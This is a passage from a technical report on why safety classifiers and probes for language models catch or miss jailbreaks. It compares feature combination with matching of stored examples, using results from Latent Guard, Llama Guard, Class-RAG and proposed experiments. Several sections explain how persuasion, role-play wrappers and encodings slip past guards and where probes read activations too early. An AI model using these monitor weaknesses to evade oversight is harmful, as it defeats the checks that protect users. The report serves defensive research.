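Defenders of feature combination can argue that a probe could detect a new attack even if the attack lacks a direction computed from known ones. The attacker gets a useful answer only if the main model interprets the harmful request correctly. Information about the request must therefore reach the main model's activations, however strange the wrapper, and a probe could read it there. The suffix and template attacks that left harmfulness high in Zhao and colleagues' tests are consistent with this argument.

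However, a model can understand exactly what a persuasive prompt asks for and still represent it as harmless. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens with Latent Guard. They computed its two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, then compared it with Llama Guard 3 on attacks that had already succeeded against the main model. The last two columns cover harmless requests that the main model had refused, and give the share that each guard correctly passed.

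| Main model | Persuasion caught: Latent Guard | Persuasion caught: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless passed: Latent Guard | Harmless passed: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 0% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% | 6.8% | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0% | 17.8% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard missed between a quarter and nearly three-fifths of the persuasion attacks, so the reply often fails even for a classifier that reads the main model's own activations. Llama Guard missed most or all of them. Latent Guard also let more of the harmless requests through, so it didn't catch more persuasion attacks just by flagging more of everything. On Qwen2, however, it caught only 53.5% of the template attacks, while Llama Guard caught 91.4%.

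The reply is even weaker for a separate classifier, because an attack only requires the main model to interpret the request correctly. If the main model can decode an encoding that a small text classifier can't, the classifier's feature for a dangerous request stays near 0 while the main model answers. Llama Guard's results on persuasion are the closest evidence for such a gap, but they don't show that the classifier's size causes it. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, about as many as the models it screened, so its training is a more likely cause.

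Even a probe on the main model can miss an attack if it reads the activations too early or along the wrong direction. If the model decodes a request only while writing its answer, a probe that reads only the prompt will stop before the evidence appears. *HARC* therefore also looks for harmfulness in the response tokens, on the hypothesis that the model may still recognise harm there after an attack has got past refusal. A probe's weights are also fixed once training ends. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories more than refusal directions do, so a new hazard could show up clearly in the activations along a direction to which the probe gives almost no weight.

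## The case that classifiers match stored examples

A classifier can match examples without learning what harmful requests have in common. The simplest version is the nearest-neighbour rule from the three-prompt example, which gives a new prompt the label of the closest training prompt. A single mislabelled training prompt then makes the classifier mislabel new prompts near it, so practical versions usually take a majority vote among the nearest few. But in a vote of five, the fifth-nearest prompt counts as much as the nearest, even if it is much further away.

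Psychologists have a model that avoids this. In an exemplar model, people categorise a new object by comparing it with every category member they remember, and closer members count for more. Medin and Schaffer proposed a model of this kind in 1978, and Nosofsky generalised it in 1986. Applied to a safety classifier, it gives

P(unsafe) = Σ_{i in U} s(x, x_i) / Σ_{all i} s(x, x_i)

s(x, x_i) = e^(−c · d(x, x_i))

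d(x, x_i) = Σ_k w_k · |x_k − x_ik|

Here x is the new prompt, x_i is the i-th training prompt and U is the set of unsafe training prompts. The similarity s is 1 for identical prompts and falls exponentially with the distance d. The model calculates d by taking the difference between the two prompts on each feature k, multiplying it by an attention weight w_k and adding up the results. The attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls. If c is very large, only the nearest training prompt matters and the model becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. If c is 0, every training prompt counts equally and the model's output is the share of training prompts that are unsafe.

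One example is a nearly blunt request inside an elaborate role-play, with r = 1, h = 0.9, c = 10 and equal attention to both features.

| Training prompt | Label | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread question | Safe | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Bread question in a role-play | Safe | 0.45 | 0.0111 |
| Blunt harmful request | Unsafe | 0.55 | 0.0041 |

The probability of "unsafe" is 0.0041 divided by the total of 0.0153, or about 0.27, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 lets the attack through.

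Exemplar models handle exceptions well. A plain sum of features gives the word "kill" the same weight in every prompt. An exemplar model stores whole prompts, so a safe question about killing a frozen program affects its verdict on similar computing questions but has little effect on its verdict on threats. It also doesn't need to identify useful examples in advance. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an advantage of theories in which people generalise from separate memories when they need to, rather than merging experiences into general summaries. Taylor and colleagues think both kinds of theory are probably right. They also warn against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour, since either mechanism can produce a correct response to something new.

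### How gradient descent could produce example matching

An ordinary safety classifier stores only its learned parameters, not the training prompts. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that it still matches examples because it is approximately a kernel machine. A kernel machine computes its output as a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, measured by a function called the kernel.

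The argument follows the effect of each training step. Write f(x) for the classifier's score on prompt x, and ∇f(x) for its gradient, the list of how much the score would rise per unit increase in each parameter. Write L_i′ for the rate at which the training penalty on example i changes as that example's score rises. This rate is negative when the score should go up, as with an unsafe prompt that the classifier scores too low. One step of gradient descent, with learning rate ε, changes the parameters by

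−ε · Σ_i L_i′ · ∇f(x_i)

and therefore changes the score of a new prompt x by approximately

−ε · Σ_i L_i′ · (∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i))

The product in brackets is a measure of similarity. It is large when the parameter changes that would raise the score of x_i would also raise the score of x. Training on an unsafe prompt thus raises the scores of the prompts that resemble it in this sense. Adding up all the steps gives

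f(x) = b + Σ_i a_i · K(x, x_i)

where b is the score before training and K, the path kernel, is the bracketed product accumulated over the whole of training. The weight a_i is an average of −L_i′, in which the stages of training where x and x_i were most similar count for most.

Domingos concludes that a network's parameters are its training examples laid on top of one another, and that the network compares each new input with all of them at once. He thinks this explains why deep networks can perform much worse as inputs get farther from the nearest training example. It also makes him doubt the usual view that deep learning works by discovering new features.

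The result holds only if the model and the training penalty are differentiable and the learning rate is close to zero. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends the formula to steps of realistic size, with an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error with a modified kernel, provided that the untrained classifier gives the same output for every input. A probe whose weights start at zero meets that condition.

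The output of a guard built on a language model generally varies from prompt to prompt even before anyone trains it on safety labels. In Domingos' formula, that initial output is b. If the language model could already recognise many harmful requests, much of the guard's verdict may come from b rather than from the labelled examples. The weights a_i also depend on the new prompt, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine, and Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret.

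Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the most relevant experiments in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, although none involved safety data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 text tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. The model had to fill a blank in a sentence with a word such as "great" or "terrible", much as a language-model guard chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Malladi and colleagues also built a kernel machine for each task, which measured the similarity between examples using the model's gradients before fine-tuning. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy on one sentiment task and the kernel machine reached 89.2%. On a task that involved classifying questions by type, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel machine reached 77.8%.

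On eight of the 14 tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, judged by thresholds the researchers set by hand. There, fine-tuning did little more than set the weight of each example, under a similarity measure the model already had. This is probably the best support for example matching in fine-tuned language models, but training a guard on many thousands of prompts gives the similarity measure far more opportunity to change.

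### Memorised rare examples

The kernel formula gives every training example a place in every verdict, but it doesn't tell us whether any single example makes much difference. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this for image classifiers. They define the memorisation of training example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i, with i in the training data) − P(correct on i, with i left out)

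The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks label an image correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.75. The influence of a training example on a test example is how much more often networks label the test example correctly when the training example is in the training set than when it is left out.

Feldman had earlier suggested why memorisation might help. Suppose the data contain many small groups, each so distinctive that a classifier can't label its members without having seen one. If a group has only one member in the training set, that member looks like a mislabelled example, since nothing else in the data supports its label. A training algorithm that memorises both kinds of example will do better on the rare groups than one that ignores both.

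Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data, then compared networks whose sample included a given image with those whose sample didn't. Removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

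They then looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on some test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found them for 1,462 ImageNet test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image. The share was 8.9% on CIFAR-100. Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45% and hardly changed it on the others. The training image and the test image it influenced usually looked very similar. Where the influence was strongest, they were nearly always close duplicates or photographs from the same series.

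If attacks are distributed like images, with thousands of role-play prompts in the training set and only one or two examples of some obscure method, a classifier could combine features to catch the common attacks and match stored examples to catch the rare ones. This extrapolates from results on images, and even there, the classification of most test images didn't depend strongly on any one training image, though it may have depended on groups of similar ones.

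Feldman and Zhang also retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network and found 38 memorised examples, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They conclude that most of the memorisation had taken place in the lower layers, which had already been trained on all the images and their labels. A probe is also a single trained layer, but the model whose activations it reads was not trained on the probe's labels, so this result doesn't show how much a probe memorises.

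### When the similarity measure is learned

The main objection to the kernel argument is that it also covers classifiers that plainly combine features. In the three-prompt example, the feature-combining classifier's score is just h, which is also the dot product of the new prompt (r, h) with the blunt harmful request at (0, 1):

r · 0 + h · 1 = h

So this classifier is a kernel machine with a single stored example, and it still catches the attack at (1, 0.9) that the nearest-neighbour rule misses. Linear probes in general are also kernel machines. Domingos notes that the path kernel of a linear model is the dot product of the two inputs. If a linear probe's weights start at zero, we can write its score for any prompt as either a sum over features or a sum over training examples. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) similarly finds that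 a kernel model and a linear model trained by gradient descent make matching predictions throughout training.

In the exemplar model, similarity falls exponentially with distance, so a few close examples can determine the classification. A dot product doesn't fall this way, so a training prompt far from the new one can contribute as much as a near one. Showing that a classifier is a kernel machine therefore doesn't show that it classifies prompts by their nearest training examples.

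Even exponential similarity can depend on learned features. In the exemplar calculation above, suppose training moves the attention weights from 0.5 each to 0.1 for role-play and 0.9 for how openly the prompt asks for harm. The new attack is now 0.19 away from the blunt harmful request and 0.81 away from the bread question in a role-play, and the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.27 to more than 0.99. The stored examples are the same, but the classifier now catches the attack because it has learned that role-play hardly matters, which a feature-combining classifier also has to learn.

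Bell and colleagues computed the exact kernel of a small network trained on artificial data and found signs that the network had learned its own measure of similarity. The similarity values didn't follow ordinary distance, and the network remained confident far from its training data. The researchers suggest that a network mostly learns, from a wide range of examples, to transform its inputs so that only a trivial calculation remains. This is nearly the opposite of Domingos' reading, although both start from much the same mathematics.

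Courtois and colleagues are more sympathetic to Domingos. They trained a network to fill in the outlines of shapes, which can be done with a simple rule of going along each row and switching between outside and inside at every border. The network was almost perfect on shapes like those in its training data but failed on more complicated ones, as Domingos would expect. They then designed a network for the one-dimensional version. Trained on rows with ten border points, it made almost no errors on rows with twenty, so it had apparently learned the rule. Small changes to the design stopped this from working. Gradient descent can therefore find a general rule, but in these experiments it needed an architecture that closely fitted the task.

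Example matching differs from combining features only if it is more specific than the kernel formula. Similarity has to fall quickly enough that a few training prompts largely determine the verdict, and it has to depend partly on things that don't make a request harmful, such as a shared wrapper. Otherwise the classifier will give the same verdicts as one that combines features that track harm.

### Guards that retrieve labelled examples

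Some guards match examples by design. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Meta to screen prompts, and tests it on prompts for image generators. Its library holds 7,050 labelled prompts, about half of them safe, each with a short explanation of its label. The system computes an embedding of each new prompt and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B then takes the prompt and the four examples as input and classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. Developers can add examples without retraining the model, and Chen and colleagues say that a fix takes minutes to hours instead of days to weeks.

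The Class-RAG paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all detection rates. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of unsafe inputs in the test, rather than 0.5 as with AUC. On test prompts from the same dataset as the training data, Class-RAG and a Llama 3 guard fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000. After eight kinds of minor text corruption, such as typos and extra punctuation, retrieval helped a little. Class-RAG averaged 0.938, and the Llama 3 guard averaged 0.908.

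On I2P++, a dataset absent from training, the ordinary guard scored 0.165 and Class-RAG 0.229. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples from the validation portions of I2P++ and another test dataset. Without any retraining, Class-RAG's score on I2P++ rose to 0.791. They also tried smaller additions, with these averages over the original and corrupted prompts:

| Examples added to the library | Average AUPRC on I2P++ |
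|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

With no retrieved examples, the average was 0.303. Examples from the wrong dataset therefore seem to have been slightly worse than none, and nearly all the benefit came from examples close to the test prompts.

This is good evidence that example matching works when the library covers the incoming prompts, but weak evidence about new attacks, because the added examples came from the same datasets as the test. I2P++ also has an obvious shortcut, since its unsafe prompts come from one collection and its safe prompts are captions from a collection of photographs. A retrieved caption can help the guard recognise another caption even if it can't recognise harm.

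Chen and colleagues also tested how far the guard follows its examples by reversing every label in the library and removing the explanations. The guard then flagged more than 99% of the safe prompts it had previously passed. Only 12% of the unsafe prompts it had caught switched to safe, so it flagged about 93% of all prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. Even a guard designed to match examples thus relied heavily on what was already in its parameters, at least when its examples labeled harmful prompts as safe.

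Retrieval doesn't have to involve labelled examples. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate-speech classifier that retrieves passages of a written policy and judges whether the content violates them. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of leading commercial systems, and developers can update the policy without retraining the classifier. This kind of classifier applies general rules to each new case, so its success isn't evidence that classifiers match stored examples.

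Class-RAG matches examples because its designers gave it a library and trained it to read what it retrieves. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers have neither the library nor that training, so Class-RAG's success doesn't show that they match examples too. The ordinary classifier's low score on I2P++ fits both accounts, since a classifier that combines features and one that matches examples can both get worse far from their training data. The comparison also gave the 1,691 new examples only to Class-RAG, and the ordinary classifier might have improved just as much if it had been fine-tuned on them. Reversing the library's labels showed directly which of Class-RAG's verdicts depended on its examples. To learn the same about an ordinary safety classifier, researchers would have to remove or relabel some of its training prompts, retrain it and see which verdicts changed, much as Feldman and Zhang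 did with images.

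## Errors each account predicts, and experiments that separate them

Even a retraining experiment can mislead, because the weights of a classifier that adds up learned features also depend on its training examples. The two accounts can describe the same calculation, as they do for a linear probe whose weights start at zero.

### One classifier, two formulas

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same for any network that ends in a weighted sum, provided that its developers trained the last layer with L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. Write x_i for the features of training example i, L_i for the penalty on the classifier's error on that example, n for the number of examples and λ for the strength of the regularisation. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

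(1/n) · Σ_i L_i + λ · |w|²

Once training has settled, very small changes to w no longer affect this total, so its derivative is zero:

(1/n) · Σ_i L_i′ · x_i + 2λ · w = 0

As in Domingos' argument, L_i′ is the rate at which the penalty changes as example i's score rises. Solving for w and multiplying by the features x of a new prompt gives

w · x = Σ_i a_i · (x_i · x), where a_i = −L_i′ / (2λn)

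The left side adds up features, and the right side adds up training examples. With the usual training penalty, unsafe examples have positive weights a_i and safe ones have negative weights. Examples that the classifier labels correctly and confidently have weights near zero. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) credits the underlying theorem to Schölkopf and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues extended it to the last layer of deep networks.

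Suppose a classifier has two features, h for a harmful topic and r for role-play, each either 0 or 1. It was trained on four prompts, and for simplicity every weight a_i is 1 or −1. The new prompt is a harmful request in a role-play, so (h, r) = (1, 1).

| Training prompt | Label | h | r | a_i | Contribution to the new prompt's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
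| Another plain harmful request | Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain harmless request | Safe | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless role-play | Safe | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 1. If we instead multiply each training prompt's features by its a_i and add the results, we get weights of 2 for h and −1 for r, so the new prompt's score is again 2 − 1 = 1.

The formulas give identical verdicts, so no experiment on this classifier's verdicts could show which formula is the real one. But experiments can measure the two properties that set example matching apart. The first is locality, which is how quickly a training example's effect fades as prompts become less like it. The second is feature density, which is how many of a prompt's features affect the verdict, including features that don't make it harmful. The classifier in the table isn't local, because each plain harmful request adds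 1 to the score of every harmful prompt, whatever else that prompt contains.

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) shows that a sum over examples can need far more than a handful of examples to reproduce a network's outputs. When the researchers applied the formula to a random subset of the training data, it did worse than a constant guess would have. One reason they give is that the theorem requires the whole training set. They didn't test the nearest examples, so the result doesn't rule out that the network's outputs depended mainly on those.

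### The partial-exposure test

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted a test from cognitive psychology to measure feature density. They call a learner rule-based if it uses as few features as it needs to separate the categories, and exemplar-based if it compares a new item with its training examples on all their features. These terms don't map exactly onto the two accounts in this report. For example, a classifier that gives role-play a negative weight combines features, but it isn't rule-based in this sense because it uses a feature it doesn't need.

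In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The learner trains on one of three sets of objects and then has to name a green circle.

| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
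| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

The cue-conflict condition measures whether a learner picks up colour or shape more easily, because the training examples don't show which one determines the name. In the zero-shot condition, circles are new, but both strategies still lead to the right answer through colour. Partial exposure adds a purple circle, called a fep. This gives a rule-based learner direct evidence that shape doesn't determine the name, since both diamonds and circles can be feps. An exemplar-based learner has no reason to prefer "dax" for the green test circle, because it is as similar to the purple circle as it is to the green diamond.

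Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into two measures. Write A for accuracy on the held-out combination in each condition:

feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar bias = A(zero-shot) − A(partial exposure)

A negative feature-level bias means the learner favours the irrelevant feature. An exemplar bias of 0 indicates rule-based generalisation, and larger values indicate more reliance on similarity across all features. All three conditions have the same number of training examples, half in each category.

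The researchers first tested the measures on models whose behaviour they understood, using points in a plane. Ordinary logistic regression had an exemplar bias of about 0. Gaussian processes, which classify points by their similarity to training points, had a high exemplar bias, and it rose when similarity fell faster with distance. Neural networks scored between the two. But logistic regression also showed a clear exemplar bias when it was given the product of the two features as an extra input. That bias disappeared when the researchers added a penalty that favours using few features. A model that combines features can therefore score as exemplar-based if it uses more features than it needs.

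They then trained a small recurrent network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. Each training set left out either the positive or the negative reviews containing "film", and they tested the network on the reviews left out.

| Condition | Reviews containing "film" in training | Accuracy on the held-out combination |
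|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | All reviews of the opposite sentiment, and no others | 19.7% |
| Zero-shot | None | 84% |
| Partial exposure | Half the reviews of the opposite sentiment | 30.1% |

The network did well in the zero-shot condition, where "film" was new to it. Once it had seen the word in reviews of the opposite sentiment, it got most of the test reviews wrong, even though the rule it had learned in the zero-shot condition would have fitted the new training data equally well. The exemplar bias is 0.54.

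I don't think this result shows that the network compared reviews with stored examples. The feature-level bias is −0.3, so the network found "film" much easier to learn than sentiment. A classifier that gave the word a large weight towards the opposite sentiment would fail in the same way. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a correlation between the word and the label can't fully explain the failure, because models they trained on other data with the same correlation were much more accurate. But those data included some examples of the tested combination, which would help both a classifier that adds up features and one that matches examples.

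Their work on celebrity photographs deals better with differences in how easy features are to learn. They trained image networks on six pairs of attributes, such as hair colour and sex. Partial exposure never clearly improved on zero-shot accuracy, and their fitted trend predicted a gap even between attributes that were equally easy to learn. In one case, more varied training data made a small network worse at the missing combination, blond men. The network recognised them as men 60% of the time when its training data included blond women, and 75% of the time when it didn't.

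### Later tests on transformers

Safety classifiers mostly use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, rather than small recurrent networks. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) repeated the partial-exposure test on transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. When the examples were in the training data, the model was entirely rule-based. When it received the examples in its input along with the question, it chose equally often between the two labels that similarity supported, as an exemplar-based learner would.

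This suggests that a fine-tuned guard, which stores what it has learned in its weights, may be less prone to example matching than a guard like Class-RAG, which receives labelled examples in its input. But the experiment's artificial data had no feature like "film" that was much easier to learn than the relevant one, so it left out a likely cause of failure in text. Chan and colleagues also tested how pretrained language models use examples in the input. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with a billion was almost purely exemplar-based. They didn't test what pretrained models learn in their weights, which is the case closest to fine-tuned guards, because that would have required controlling the training data and retraining at a large scale.

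*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on any one behavioural test. Jian and Manning (2026) had concluded that GPT-2 learns how classes of verbs differ before it learns the peculiarities of individual verbs. Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same criteria to simulated learners that could only memorise, estimating each verb's use from observations of that verb alone, with no representation of classes. One kind of learner still appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs. Another could produce either order, depending on how strongly it reacted to single observations.

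This is partly because the test for class differences compared distances by rank, while the test for individual differences required a distance to pass a fixed threshold. Detection rates also depend on a threshold, so a partial-exposure test on a safety classifier should report changes in the scores themselves. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that the two kinds of knowledge may not be separable in a network whose weights encode class and item information together.

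### Adding harmless role-play

No published study appears to have run the partial-exposure test on a safety classifier, but the test would be easy to adapt. Researchers would train one classifier on plain harmful and plain harmless requests, and a second on the same data with half of the harmless requests replaced by harmless role-plays. They would then test both on harmful role-plays, which are in neither training set.

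For example matching, we can use the exemplar formula with a similarity of e^(−distance), where distance is the number of features on which two prompts differ. A harmful role-play differs from a plain harmful request on one feature and from a plain harmless request on two. With equal numbers of each, the first classifier gives

P(unsafe) = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.73

Harmless role-plays also differ from harmful ones on only one feature. If they make up a quarter of the second classifier's training data, its probability is

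P(unsafe) = 0.5·e^(−1) / (0.5·e^(−1) + 0.25·e^(−2) + 0.25·e^(−1)) ≈ 0.59

Dasgupta and colleagues' exemplar-based learner would favour neither label here. The formula still favours "unsafe" because the training data contain twice as many plain harmful requests as harmless role-plays. With equal numbers of the three kinds of prompt, the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.42. A classifier that follows the rule "harmful topic means unsafe" would give the same label throughout.

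An additive classifier's probability can also fall, so a fall from 0.73 to 0.59 wouldn't show that the classifier matches examples. In an L2-regularised logistic regression, the weight for role-play is the sum of a_i over all training prompts with r = 1. Those prompts are all safe, so every a_i in the sum is negative, and so is the weight. In the four-prompt example, the weights are 2 for a harmful topic and −1 for role-play, and a constant of −1 puts the boundary halfway between plain harmful and plain harmless requests. The harmful role-play then has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.50. If the harmless role-play in the training data had been another plain request, the weight for role-play would have been 0 and the probability 0.73. The harmless role-play therefore lowers the additive classifier's probability from 0.73 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 to 0.59 for example matching.

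Researchers could separate the two accounts by adding harmless role-plays on only some topics. Suppose half the training prompts in each class are about computing and half are about finance, and a difference in topic adds 2 to the distance between prompts. The researchers replace half of the harmless computing requests with harmless role-plays about computing and leave the finance prompts unchanged. Each class is still split evenly between the two topics, so topic alone doesn't predict the label.

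| Classifier | Harmful role-play before the change | After, about computing | After, about finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example matching | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Additive, with a negative weight for role-play | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On computing, the two classifiers give almost the same results. On finance, the example-matching classifier's score hardly falls, because the new harmless role-plays are far away. The additive classifier's score falls by the same amount on both topics, because it has only one weight for role-play. Testing whether the score falls only on topics near the added prompts therefore helps distinguish the two accounts.

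A local fall could also occur if an earlier layer computes a separate feature for role-play about computing and the classifier gives only that feature a negative weight. Researchers could test for this by using many topics at different distances from computing. Under example matching, the fall should shrink gradually as topics become less similar to computing. A feature for computing should instead affect about equally everything that the model represents as computing.

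Researchers also can't make role-play completely new to a classifier built on a pretrained language model, which will have seen plenty of it in pretraining. They control only which kinds of role-play have safety labels, so the classifier might pass the test using something it learned in pretraining.

### Predicted errors

The harm-tracking and surface versions of feature combination often make different predictions, so the table gives each its own column.

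| Test | Example matching | Harm features | Surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of known parts | Missed if the nearest training prompts are harmless uses of the same wrapper | Caught if the classifier still detects the harmful request | Caught if the usual warning words remain and the wrapper has no strong negative weight |
| Wholly new wrapper | Depends on which training prompts the text happens to resemble | Caught unless the wrapper hides the harm from the classifier | Missed if the wrapper removes the warning words |
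| Harmless near-copy of an attack | Flagged, unless the training data include similar harmless prompts | Passed | Flagged if the edit leaves the warning words in place |
| Deletion of the nearest training examples | Verdicts change on nearby prompts and rarely elsewhere | Little change if other examples teach the same features | Little change if other examples contain the same words |
| Error against distance from the training data | Rises steadily | Stays low until harm becomes hard to detect | Follows the presence of warning words |

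These predictions are inferences from the two accounts, and they hold only for clear cases. A classifier that uses both mechanisms could match one column on some rows and the other column on the rest.

Researchers have tested safety classifiers on wrappers absent from training, such as Kramár and colleagues' published jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested its input classifier on prompts transformed in ways that its training data didn't include. The system's output classifiers, which screen the main model's answers, did better on these new attacks than on familiar ones. The paper suggests that the answers may have been familiar even though the prompts weren't, and that the new attacks may have made the main model's answers worse in ways that looked suspicious. Researchers therefore need to check whether a new wrapper is new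 to the classifier they are testing.

Researchers have also tested safety classifiers on harmless near-copies of attacks, and Zhao and colleagues' harmless requests that sound dangerous are closely related. The best evidence on deletion and distance comes from other kinds of classifier and other tasks.

### Deleting the nearest examples

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers below 100, but left out all 441 problems in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The training set still contained more than 95% of the problems, and GPT-2 could learn the task perfectly from a random 70%, so it had enough data. It still failed on problems in the middle of the missing block, though it answered those near the edges correctly. When the missing block was only about 10 numbers wide, it answered every problem correctly. Example matching predicts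 these gaps in accuracy, which also appeared with larger models and wider ranges of numbers.

When the researchers trained GPT-2 to write out each digit of the calculation, it failed on different problems. It got 42 + 43 right and 47 + 48 wrong. The second problem requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and no training problem had included that step. The model was combining steps it knew and failing when deletion had removed a step it needed. A deletion test on a safety classifier could mislead in the same way. If the deleted prompts were the only ones that used some feature, such as a particular encoding, the feature-combination account would also predict failure.

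Deleting training examples can also change the verdicts of a classifier that combines features by design. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a given verdict. They used L2-regularised logistic regression, which we can write as either sum, with word counts or text embeddings from the language model BERT as features. These were the results for hate speech.

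| Features | Verdicts for which the search found a set | Verdicts that changed after retraining | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| BERT embeddings | 53% | 44% | 239 |

Some sets were much smaller. The film-review classifier, which used word counts or embeddings, changed its verdict on one review after a single training review was removed. The two reviews shared some striking words but had little else in common. Yang and colleagues chose examples by their estimated influence on the verdict, not by closeness, so these results don't test locality. But they show that a reversed verdict isn't enough evidence of example matching.

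Retraining can also change a classifier's verdict by chance. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) studied 40 mistakes by a BERT classifier for toxic comments, all with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Retraining on exactly the same data corrected 30% of them. Retraining after removing one influential word from each of the 200 training comments that contributed most to a mistake corrected 70%. Choosing the words by a different method corrected only 30%, no better than retraining alone. Any deletion test therefore needs a control that repeats the retraining several times with nothing deleted. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which removed influential training data from fine-tuned AI assistants, retrained 12 times for each experiment, with different starting weights and data orders.

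The results also depend on how researchers define "nearest". *LoRIF* (2026) describes a jailbreak-style training example for the language model OLMo-3-7B that two gradient-based methods ranked as the most influential for many queries, but that a similarity search over the model's representations didn't retrieve. Researchers who deleted only the examples found by such a search could miss the most influential one and wrongly conclude that the verdict didn't depend on particular examples. They should repeat the test with more than one measure of closeness.

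*Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) changed labels instead of deleting examples. The researchers found the training examples that most influenced a detector's verdicts on veiled insults, which it tended to miss, and retrained it with new labels for those examples. Labelling them all offensive improved detection of veiled insults more than correcting only the mislabelled ones, even though some of the rest were harmless. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the detector flagging comments more readily in general. Testing this would require measuring changes on distant prompts and on harmless ones.

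No published study appears to have run a deletion test on a guard that screens prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does related work, tracing a language model's refusals to particular pairs of training examples, but refusal is the main model's own behaviour rather than a separate guard's. A suitable experiment would delete the training examples nearest to a chosen set of attacks and, as a control, delete the same number of random examples with the same labels. It would retrain the guard many times after each kind of deletion, then compare how its results change on the chosen attacks and on attacks further away. Example matching predicts that deleting the nearest examples will cause a large change on the chosen attacks but little change on the others, and that deleting random examples will cause little change on either.

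### Errors and distance

Measuring error against distance takes less compute because it requires no retraining. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) does this for classifiers that look for security flaws in code. Its data consist of 8,065 pairs, each with a flawed piece of code and its repaired version. The two usually differ by a small edit, so the repaired version resembles a harmless near-copy of an attack.

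Researchers sorted test items into ten equal groups by their distance from the most similar training example. The accuracy of their fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the furthest, slightly below chance. The share of repaired code that the classifier flagged rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

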